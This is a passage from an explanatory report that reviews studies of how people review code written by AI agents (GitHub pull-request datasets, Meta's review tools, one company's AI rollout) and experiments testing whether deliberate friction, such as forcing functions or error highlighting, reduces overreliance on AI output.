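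Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may have been too small to give reliable results. There is also some evidence that comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which seeing an existing comment about one bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds, and reminded them of a kind they didn't usually look for. Reviewers may treat a single comment as a hint, but a full review may lead them to think the work is already done.

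In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. They had found useful ways to deal with the other serious problems of reviewing with AI, but not with this one. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after reviewers have finished their own, which would help find more faults but would not save time.

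### How Meta tried to shorten the wait

Meta requires a review of every code change, and it set out to make reviews faster without making them more superficial. It tried to reduce "Time In Review", which is how long a change spends waiting for reviewers to act, while monitoring "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at the change (Meta, 2022). A fall in Eyeball Time would suggest that people were approving changes without reading them.

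At Meta, the typical change waited a few hours for review in early 2021, but the slowest quarter took up to a day longer. Engineers whose slowest changes waited longer were less satisfied with the review process. Meta therefore built a bot that identifies the reviewers most likely to respond to an overdue change and sends them a reminder. In an experiment, the bot cut the average Time In Review by 7% and the share of changes that waited more than three days by 12%. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* adds that the project began with a trial by 15 volunteer teams.

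A reminder can shorten the queue without changing how long anyone reads. Thoroughness is more at risk from another Meta feature, which offers reviewers a new change as soon as they finish one, an idea Meta took from streaming services. Review actions per day rose by 17%, but these include approvals, so the increase could reflect more reviewing or just more clicking. Eyeball Time could help distinguish the two, but Meta's account gives no figures for it. The programme is a good example of how to measure whether faster review is less thorough, but it is only weak evidence that Meta's reviews stayed thorough.

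Even a steady Eyeball Time wouldn't prove that reviews were as thorough as before. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people as they reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by AI. They spent more time on the labelled code but didn't examine it more thoroughly.

Meta has also shortened the wait by taking people out of some reviews. *RADAR* describes a system there that automatically approves a change if it passes a series of safety checks, including one by an AI reviewer. The system has handled more than 535,000 changes and cut waiting time by 35%. Engineers later undid these changes at one-thirteenth of the usual rate. But the checks select the safest changes, which engineers would rarely have undone anyway, so the low rate doesn't show that the system reviews code as well as people do.

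The changes that people still review have become much longer. According to DX's *What are code reviews even for*, the number of significant lines per human-submitted change at Meta rose by 106% in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. If Eyeball Time per change had stayed the same over that year, it would have hidden the fact that reviewers were spending less than half as long on each line.

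## What has happened to code review since AI agents began submitting code?

Coding agents have made it easy to propose a change to a program, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is good. If a team submits twice as many pull requests but spends no more time on review, each one gets half as much review time, and reviewers miss more than twice as many faults, unless the agents' code has fewer faults.

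Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review and found two common responses to the extra load from AI agents. Some programmers skim, and others spend more of their day reviewing, which many find more tiring than writing code. Programmers also wrote that a change might be harder to check when an agent wrote it, because the code looks polished, which can put a reviewer off guard, and because there may be nobody who can explain why it works the way it does. These opinions come from people who felt strongly enough to publish them, so they are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence.

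Agents are clearly submitting more code. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub, the website where most public code review happens, reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. The same article cites Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. Faros compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. In the high-use periods, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. Other things at these companies will also have changed between the two periods, so AI may not be responsible for all of the difference.

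### How often does anyone review an agent's work?

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests by five coding agents: Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of these pull requests, all from projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked), and found no recorded review for 61.4%.

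That figure includes reviews by AI systems. Many projects now use software that automatically comments on each new pull request. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that when one AI product reviewed another's pull request, the first review typically arrived 1.2 minutes after the pull request opened. In the data from Duma and colleagues, AI systems were the only reviewers for more than half of the pull requests that had a review. Only 15.9% of all the agents' pull requests had any recorded involvement by a person.

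This is less alarming when compared with how the same projects treat code written by people. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people, using only projects that had both kinds in the dataset. The agents' pull requests were slightly more likely to get a review of some kind (71.1% against 65.5%). A person took part about as often in both groups, in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

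The two sets of figures differ so much because they cover different projects. Subtracting one from the other leaves the projects outside the comparison, where about 74% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review. AIDev takes its human-written pull requests from more popular projects, which probably have more people available to review. Many of the other projects may have only one developer, with no colleague to ask. The 61.4% is therefore much better evidence of where people use agents than of whether agents made anyone review less.

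People's behavior during reviews differed more. Among pull requests that had a review, 8.1% of those by agents were reviewed only by people, compared with 25.2% of those by humans. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% of the comments on human work. Someone who gives such an instruction may have read every line or only seen that an automatic test failed. Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed remarks about the code, so the remaining comments are not all close criticism either.

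They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. If projects give agents the simpler jobs, the agents' work may need less human attention.

### Do reviewers approve more as they get used to agents?

A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at how people's choices shifted as they reviewed more work by agents. The study also used AIDev, and covered the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. These people wrote 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

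Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and 20% did not change.

People also commented less. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same period, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. This includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a growing backlog combined with habituation.

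One of their arguments for habituation is that the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They reason that someone with good grounds for trusting the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely as before. This argument is weak for two reasons. Under the cost-benefit rule, someone who has learned that a tool makes fewer mistakes has good reason to inspect its work less. And a reviewer who finds less to object to will leave fewer comments, however closely they read.

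### Could better code explain the rise?

Yu and colleagues analysed four agents separately, and all four received updates during 2025, so the agents' code may simply have improved. They had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, but they did make several relevant checks.

They first checked whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of the agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation, but better agent code would produce the same pattern. The human comparison is also flawed, because it used 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev, and Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of them, nearly one in six, as the work of bots or agents.

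In another check, among people who had reviewed work by more than one agent, approval rates for Codex, Copilot and Devin each rose by about nine percentage points. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed, because an improvement in one agent's code would not affect approvals of another's. But the agents could all have improved at once, and the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

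In the most relevant check, Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. If the code got better over time, the date of a review should predict approval, whereas if people got used to agents, the number of reviews they had already done should predict it. They fitted a statistical model to each reviewer and found that experience mattered and the date hardly did. This is some evidence that people got used to agents, but each person's experience grows as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate reliably with a typical record of 17 reviews. Experience could also lead to more approvals for reasons other than inattention. Someone who works with an agent for months may learn which jobs it does well and stop giving it the others.

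*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) re-examined the same reviews to see whether the comments had become poorer. It scored 10,104 comments on four measures: how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often the comment named a specific file, function or line, and whether it asked a question or called for a change. None of the four declined as people gained experience. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end. The paper also describes the rise in approvals as small and gradual.

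Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as specific as before. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people were steadily giving up on review, because someone who approves a change without a word leaves no comment to score. The comments were also short to begin with, half of them 11 words or fewer, which makes a decline in quality hard to detect.

Using software that compares the meaning of sentences, the researchers found that people's later comments did differ from their earlier ones. But each person's comments changed in a different way, as might happen if people had moved on to other parts of a project.

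### Merging without review became rarer

Agarwal and colleagues followed public projects for longer and found the opposite trend. They sampled 3,000 projects with at least ten stars that had pull requests from both agents and people, and retrieved records for 2,860. The share of agents' pull requests that went into these projects without human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%.

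A minority of projects accounted for most of the early unreviewed merges. In the median project, the share of pull requests merged without review was close to zero every month, for both agents and people. But the decline extended beyond a few very busy projects. Among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

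Merging also slowed down. The median time from opening to merging an agent-written pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours in early 2026. For human-written pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight.

Projects that merged some work unreviewed seem to have been selective about it. They merged 69% of the agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share varied much less with the type of work. If a faulty test does less damage than a faulty bug fix, this pattern roughly follows the cost-benefit rule, although a bad test can also hide faults later.

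Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend conflicts with the one that Yu and colleagues found. The two are easier to reconcile once one looks at what each group measured:

| Study | Period | Whose work | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | All agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars | Any recorded review, including by AI |
| Yu and colleagues | January to July 2025 | 400 people who each reviewed at least ten | Approvals and comments within each review |
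| Agarwal and colleagues | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 | Merged pull requests in 2,860 projects with at least ten stars | Any review by a person |

Yu and colleagues had data only on reviewed pull requests, so they could not have detected a decline in unreviewed merges. Agarwal and colleagues counted a change as reviewed even if the reviewer wrote only one word.

Both trends could therefore be real. If people review 50 of 100 merged pull requests and leave an average of 1.01 comments on each one they review, the code gets about 51 human comments in total. If they later review 88 of 100 but leave an average of only 0.79 comments, the total rises to about 70. These figures come from two different samples, so they show only that the findings are compatible.

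The periods also overlap by only about three months. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed may have become more or less careful after July 2025, and there seems to be no later study of individual reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 from leading open-source AI projects. It reports that output went up and human review comments per line of code went down. Comments per line can fall just because changes get longer, as with the defect counts at Cisco, so this is only weak evidence that people read less.

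### Does the person who started the agent count as a reviewer?

A developer asks an agent for a change, looks over the result and merges it. One could say either that the agent wrote the code and the developer reviewed it, or that the developer wrote the code with a tool and nobody else has looked at it.

The choice matters a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who took part in the review of merged pull requests, averaged across projects:

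| People who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer behind the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's depends on how the developer who started the agent is classified. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of those written by people. If the developer counts as the author, the agents' figure drops to 25.4%, about half the figure for people.

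The drop in unreviewed merges also depends on this choice, because a comment from the developer behind the change counted as a human review. Reviews involving someone else became only slightly more common. Most of the improvement came from changes that previously had no recorded review.

The account that opens a pull request can have a similar effect. Some agents submit work under their own accounts, and others under the account of the developer using them. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, counted pull requests that had no comment or review from anyone except bots and the account that opened them. Among merged pull requests, these made up fewer than 2% of those from agents' own accounts, 79% of those that an agent had helped with but a developer had opened, and 19.8% of those that were purely human work.

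The gap between 2% and 79% comes partly from the rule for counting outside feedback. When an agent uses its own account, a comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as outside feedback. When the agent uses the developer's account, the same comment comes from the pull request's creator and doesn't count. The gap may also reflect differences in the work, but it's unlikely that people almost always check one kind of agent and largely ignore the other.

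The mix of agents therefore affects any overall figure. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21,799 (65%) of the 33,596 pull requests Duma and colleagues used came from Codex. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that people typically merged or closed a Codex pull request within an hour, compared with nine hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Findings about how people treat "agents" in this dataset mostly describe how they used Codex in its first months.

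Yoshioka and colleagues also found that 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that had submitted them, compared with 57.6% of the human ones. GitHub lets only people with permission to change a project merge pull requests, so most of these submissions came from people who owned the project or were already trusted to change it.

Whether the developer should count as a reviewer depends on what the review is for. A careful reading by the developer is useful for catching faults, and may work better than rereading one's own code because the developer comes to it fresh. But the developer also wrote the agent's instructions, and is likely to miss a fault caused by a misunderstanding in them. The developer's reading can't replace review by someone else for other purposes, such as spreading knowledge through the team and making a second person accountable. If the developer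 merged the code without reading it, there may be nobody who understands it.

### Did lighter review lead to more repairs?

If people let more faults through, projects should have to repair more of the code afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for such repairs in the 30 days after a merge. The researchers collected later pull requests that carried a bug-fix label and changed at least one of the same files. An AI model then judged whether each one repaired the earlier change. The researchers checked 60 of the repairs the model had identified and agreed with 54.

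Over the same period, the researchers found that 3.7% of the agents' merged pull requests needed a repair of this kind, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work, with a statistical range of 1.10 to 2.39. In about 70% of cases, the agent that had made the original change also submitted the repair.

This doesn't show that light review was the reason, because agents might make more mistakes than people even if reviewers treated both alike. A better test is to compare agents' pull requests that got more review with those that got less. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this across all projects together, the changes that later needed repair had spent slightly less time in review and had slightly fewer review comments and decisions. This is what one would expect if light review let faults through.

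The link between lighter review and more bugs across all projects disappeared when changes were compared within the same project, allowing for the number of files. Time in review had no clear effect. A change with ten times as many review comments and decisions had 2.4 times the odds of needing a repair, and one with ten times as many rounds of edits had 6.1 times the odds. More review can hardly have caused the faults. As with the files that Rahman, Codabux and Roy studied, difficult changes probably attract more comments and also go wrong more often. The link across all projects may exist because some projects both review lightly and have more bugs.

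The agents rank differently by how often projects undo their changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counts how many of 26,283 merged pull requests projects reverted, or completely undid, within 90 days. It reports that projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human changes and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were not measurably different from the human rate.

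Codex complicates the theory that quick review causes trouble. People decided on its pull requests fastest, yet reverted few of them. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 5.5% of its merged changes needed a repair, the highest share of the five agents. Its users may have given it small jobs, where a fault is easier to patch than to undo. They may also have checked its work before opening the pull request, in which case the quick decision followed a review that GitHub didn't record.

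Counting repairs also misses faults that nobody has noticed. A project that reviews carelessly may also be slow to find its bugs, which would make its code look better than it is. Thirty days is a short time in which to find a security hole that nobody has tried to exploit. These data end in mid-2025, so they can't show whether repairs became less common as unreviewed merges did.

### What public records leave out

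Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including those that someone approved silently, because they could not tell a careful silent reader from someone who never opened the file. Their 61.4% may therefore overstate the share that nobody reviewed. It could also understate that share, because some people who typed "lgtm" may have read nothing.

Developers may now be doing more of their code review outside pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers write, review and merge code within a conversation with an agent. A developer can ask the agent to explain a change, object to it and get a new version before anything reaches GitHub. Some projects have turned pull requests off, so they will be missing from any new sample of pull requests. If careful reviewers move to such tools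 first, review will look worse in public records than it is.

The label "human" is also becoming less reliable. Researchers identify agents by account names, branch names and marks in the text, but a developer who pastes in an agent's code under their own name may leave none of these. By 2026, the pull requests labeled "human" and used for comparison probably contain a good deal of AI-written code.

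Most paid programming happens at private companies, which rarely open their records to researchers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one exception, a medium-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and include logs of who used which tool and when.

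After ten months, the company was close to its target and labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and the added ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved pull requests without commenting.

This is the clearest record of the pressure that programmers describe. Yet He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company reverted, or in fixes after merging. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or people may have cut back on reviews that rarely found anything. Some of the harm may appear only after the study period. When output doubles, a steady revert rate also means twice as many reverted changes. A company this keen on AI may not be typical.

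Public evidence about code review at the companies that build AI models comes mostly from what employees choose to say. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors should regularly ask staff to explain, without an AI's help, the work they have approved. This would test whether anyone understood the code, which approval records can't show.

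### Is ease of use the cause?

None of these studies isolates the effect of friction on review. Agents made code easier to produce, but approving and merging a pull request on GitHub takes the same few clicks whether a person or an agent wrote it. Easier approval therefore can't explain any decline in how thoroughly people review code.

Ease of use could still affect review indirectly, through the volume of code, and what happened at the company that He and colleagues studied fits this explanation well. But over the same months, the agents improved, automated reviewers became common and took over some of the work, and agent use spread from early enthusiasts to a much wider group. Each of these changes could also affect how people review code.

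The effort needed to check code may also have changed, though it is not clear in which direction. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. That could mean that AI code is harder to get right, or that reviewers are more suspicious of it. Either way, it shows that people who engage with AI code do not always approve it without scrutiny. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said their willingness to review AI-written code depended on whether it came with a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it. A pull request without these leaves much of the checking to the reviewer.

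He and colleagues were best placed to separate cause from coincidence because developers at the company took up AI tools at different times. They compared each developer's change in output after that date with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, which gives fairly strong evidence that the tools raised output. This method doesn't work for review because reviewers receive code from many colleagues, some using AI and some not, so there is no single date on which a reviewer's own work changed. The rise in silent approvals is therefore a company-wide trend, and it began when management was asking everyone to merge more.

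## Does friction added on purpose help people catch errors?

Records of real code reviews can't isolate the effect of friction, because too much else changed when coding agents arrived. Researchers can isolate it better in experiments, where they add a step for some people, leave it out for others and count the errors each group catches. Many of the steps they have tried are cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. For example, a program might ask users for their own answer first.

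The idea comes from medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, explain that doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often have the knowledge they need, but reason in a biased way or put the facts together badly. One remedy is to teach doctors about these mistakes and rely on them to remember. Another is to build a step into the decision, such as a checklist, a pause to reconsider or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Studies cited in the paper found that the built-in step improves diagnoses more than the teaching does.

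Under the cost-benefit rule, a forcing function can work by making people do part of the check in advance. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes, mostly spent working out one's own answer, and saves 1.2 minutes on average. A rational user would skip it. But if the software makes the user spend 90 seconds on their own answer first, comparing it with the AI's takes only another 30 seconds, so a rational user would finish the check. The whole check still takes longer than it saves, so the forced step makes sense only if a fault would do more damage than the user allows for, perhaps because other people would bear some of it.

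### Clicking, deciding or waiting first

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of flavour and carbohydrate content. In a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the highest in carbohydrates. The results cover 199 participants, because the researchers excluded 49 who often picked ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who tried only designs that the paper doesn't report.

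Some participants worked without the AI, and others saw its suggestion immediately. The researchers also tested three forcing functions. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Each participant tried two of the designs.

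The results for finding the right ingredient to replace were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions, a form of deliberate friction, reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points. But on meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people still did much better with no AI. Their accuracy was 41 points lower when they saw the wrong suggestion immediately, and forcing functions recovered 19 of those points.

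Accuracy across all meals rose by only 1 point, although a 19-point gain on a quarter of them would by itself have raised it by almost 5. This suggests that the forcing functions also caused some underreliance. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% with a forcing function. These are rough estimates, and the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

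If the estimate is right, the forcing functions would leave accuracy unchanged with an AI that is wrong about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. They could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug prescription. People might also respond differently to a more reliable AI.

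### Do forcing functions help some people more than others?

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people did best on the AI's wrong answers with the designs they liked and trusted least. But the differences in average ratings were small. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave an average rating of 3.62 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.78 when the suggestion appeared immediately, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64) but did not find the task more difficult.

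The researchers also used a four-item questionnaire to measure need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into two halves by score. Forcing functions cut overreliance from 77% to 57% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between people who already do well and everyone else.

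The evidence is mixed on whether forcing functions, which add friction on purpose, help more when people enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people who found the right ingredient to replace by 21 points in the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more and by 17 points in the other half. Both gains were significant. The gap was clearer when participants also had to pick the best replacement. Success rose from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more and from 3% to 6% in the other half. Even if only the larger of these gains were significant, that wouldn't show that the groups differ. The people who enjoyed thinking more were also the ones who liked the forcing functions less than the ordinary design.

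In a later experiment, however, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence (*AI Watchdog*, 2026). The interventions were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. The result may differ from that of the meal experiment because most people can see the bread on a plate, but few can judge for themselves how dangerous a patient is.

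### Questioning an AI's plan

In a study of 214 people in the UK and the US, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on the kind of plan that some AI tools show before they start work. Each person did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting, and received an AI-written plan and draft for each. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

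After a first look at the plan and draft, one group just clicked "Proceed". A second group chose a step and identified an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. A third group did a what-if exercise, in which they picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for the planted errors.

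People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and people who did the what-if exercise accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant but small, with an association of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Doing both exercises was not measurably better than doing one. No group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that either exercise helped people catch errors.

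The researchers also measured underreliance, using the two tasks without errors. It was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who did no exercise, although these differences could be due to chance. The results therefore give no sign that looking for assumptions made people reject good work.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and between tasks, seems to contradict the first. It estimates that people correctly judged whether an output had an error 33% of the time with the assumptions exercise, 42% with both exercises, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if exercise. If these estimates are right, the assumptions exercise makes people worse at reviewing.

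The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. In it, people did better on the tasks with errors, whereas in the unadjusted results they did worse, and Ghosh and colleagues at one point describe the 33% as a reduction in mistakes. If the figures are error rates, accuracy was 67% with the assumptions exercise and 48% with no exercise. But the paper defines the measure as correct judgements, and the difference between the two groups is not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It is therefore uncertain whether looking for assumptions helps.

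The assumptions exercise didn't measurably raise people's reported mental load. People rated the double exercise as the most helpful even though it didn't measurably reduce overreliance, so their ratings were a poor guide to what worked. Their ratings of the two single exercises didn't differ reliably.

In separate interviews, 12 people tried both single exercises, and some described how looking for assumptions had helped. One had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. During the exercise, they went back to a particular step and noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information the task hadn't supplied.

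The experiment may understate how much such exercises could help in ordinary work. Every group, including the one that only clicked "Proceed", had to rate the AI's work twice and write feedback on it, with a bonus for good feedback. Everyone therefore had some reason to look for problems, which office workers approving a plan may not have.

### Marking where the errors might be

Forcing functions leave people to find errors themselves. MIT and the consulting firm Accenture instead tried highlighting possible errors. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that all 140 participants were research professionals at Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer.

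MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* gives the details. Participants had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, a familiar kind of task. They received text from ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked and could consult any source. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- Without highlighting, participants saw only the text.
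- With error highlighting, orange marked statements that might be false, and a list in blue below the text showed what ChatGPT had left out.
- With full highlighting, purple also marked passages that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably right.

Participants without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary than those with it, and 10% more in the second. These are relative differences, so they don't show what share of errors either group caught. Highlighting helped much more with omissions. Participants detected 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with error highlighting and 48% with full highlighting.

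People with full highlighting also spent 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second than people without highlighting. Those with error highlighting did not take significantly longer. Marking the passages that were probably right thus added time without helping people find more omissions.

The researchers describe this highlighting as friction, but it mainly makes checking easier. A list of missing points saves the reader from comparing the whole text with the prompt. The highlights also create work, because the reader has to look into each one, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether extra effort helps by itself.

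The Accenture experiment also doesn't show how often people catch errors that a tool fails to mark. The researchers deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, but the article gives no separate catch rate for them. Developers who started from an AI-written code review in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues mostly commented on the lines it pointed to, so people might search unmarked text less carefully. People also helped produce the highlighting in the Accenture experiment, and a fully automatic tool might miss more errors and mark more true statements as doubtful. The article doesn't report how often participants removed true statements, so it's unclear whether they relied on the tool too little.

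The researchers asked the three groups whether they were now more aware of what errors to look for, and the groups gave almost the same answers. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline suggests that users may overestimate their ability to detect errors. The answers may instead have been accurate, since a person who corrects a statement because it is shown in orange may not learn to recognise false statements that aren't.

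### An extra click before the answer

Friction can also come before an AI's answer, to discourage people from asking for help they don't need. The second button in the experiment by Collins and colleagues was meant to do this. Participants first took a quiz with five questions on each of four topics. The button, which reminded them of their own score and the model's, appeared only on topics where they had scored higher than the model. Of the 53 people who could get this button, 49 got it for mathematics, 42 for US foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology.

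Five questions are too few to establish whether a person is better than the model. The model got about 30% of the mathematics questions right, so anyone who answered at least two of the five correctly would seem to beat it. Someone guessing at random among four options would do that about 37% of the time.

People also opened fewer of the model's answers in biology, which is a warning about underreliance. The model was right about 90% of the time in biology, while people in both groups averaged 67%, so its answers could have helped most there. Seeing how badly the model did in mathematics may have put people off using it for biology too. They did no worse as a result, but the experiment shows that friction meant for one kind of question can affect another.

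It is also unclear whether the click had any effect of its own. One participant gave "being told the AI would mostly get it wrong" as a reason for not opening an answer. Under the cost-benefit rule, that information should matter more than an extra click, which takes about a second. Comparing a group that only had to click with a group that only saw the scores would separate the two effects. Collins and colleagues also didn't record people's own answers before showing them the model's choice, so they couldn't measure how often people adopted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

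### When answering questions makes people check less

Many AI assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether a traveller prefers a cheaper hotel or a more central one. Answering these questions is a form of acceptance effort, but it also makes people think about the task, so it might improve review.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that answering questions about their preferences first made people less likely to catch an AI assistant's errors. In their experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Each person got three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still visible on the screen. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the others answered none.

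| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the correct recommendations and more of the faulty ones. Greater trust in the assistant could explain this, although their trust ratings didn't change measurably. They did feel better understood and saw less need to double-check the recommendations.

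The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. In the smart-lock task, for example, a participant might say they preferred to install the lock themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive and they needed it installed within one. People accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations unchanged and named the error in 23% of cases when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 43% and named the error in 37% when it concerned the topic the assistant hadn't asked about.

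The questions' effect may not have come entirely from making people feel that a topic was settled. The questions also made the recommendations fit people's preferences better, while the group without questions got options chosen at random. That group therefore had more reason to ask for changes, and its members made requests based on personal preference for 19% of recommendations, compared with 11% in the group that was asked questions. People could also reject an error-free recommendation because it didn't suit them, so doing so wasn't necessarily underreliance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

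Even so, the result shows that getting people to think about a task doesn't always make them better at checking it. Participants had thought about whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, but this didn't help them notice the delivery date.

### Does it matter what kind of effort people make?

Depending on the design, the user must wait, click, make a judgement or give a reason. Buçinca and colleagues compared the first three in one experiment and found no significant differences. But only about 44 people on average tried each design, so one could be considerably better than the others without the experiment detecting it. If all three work equally well, the click is the obvious choice because it takes the least time.

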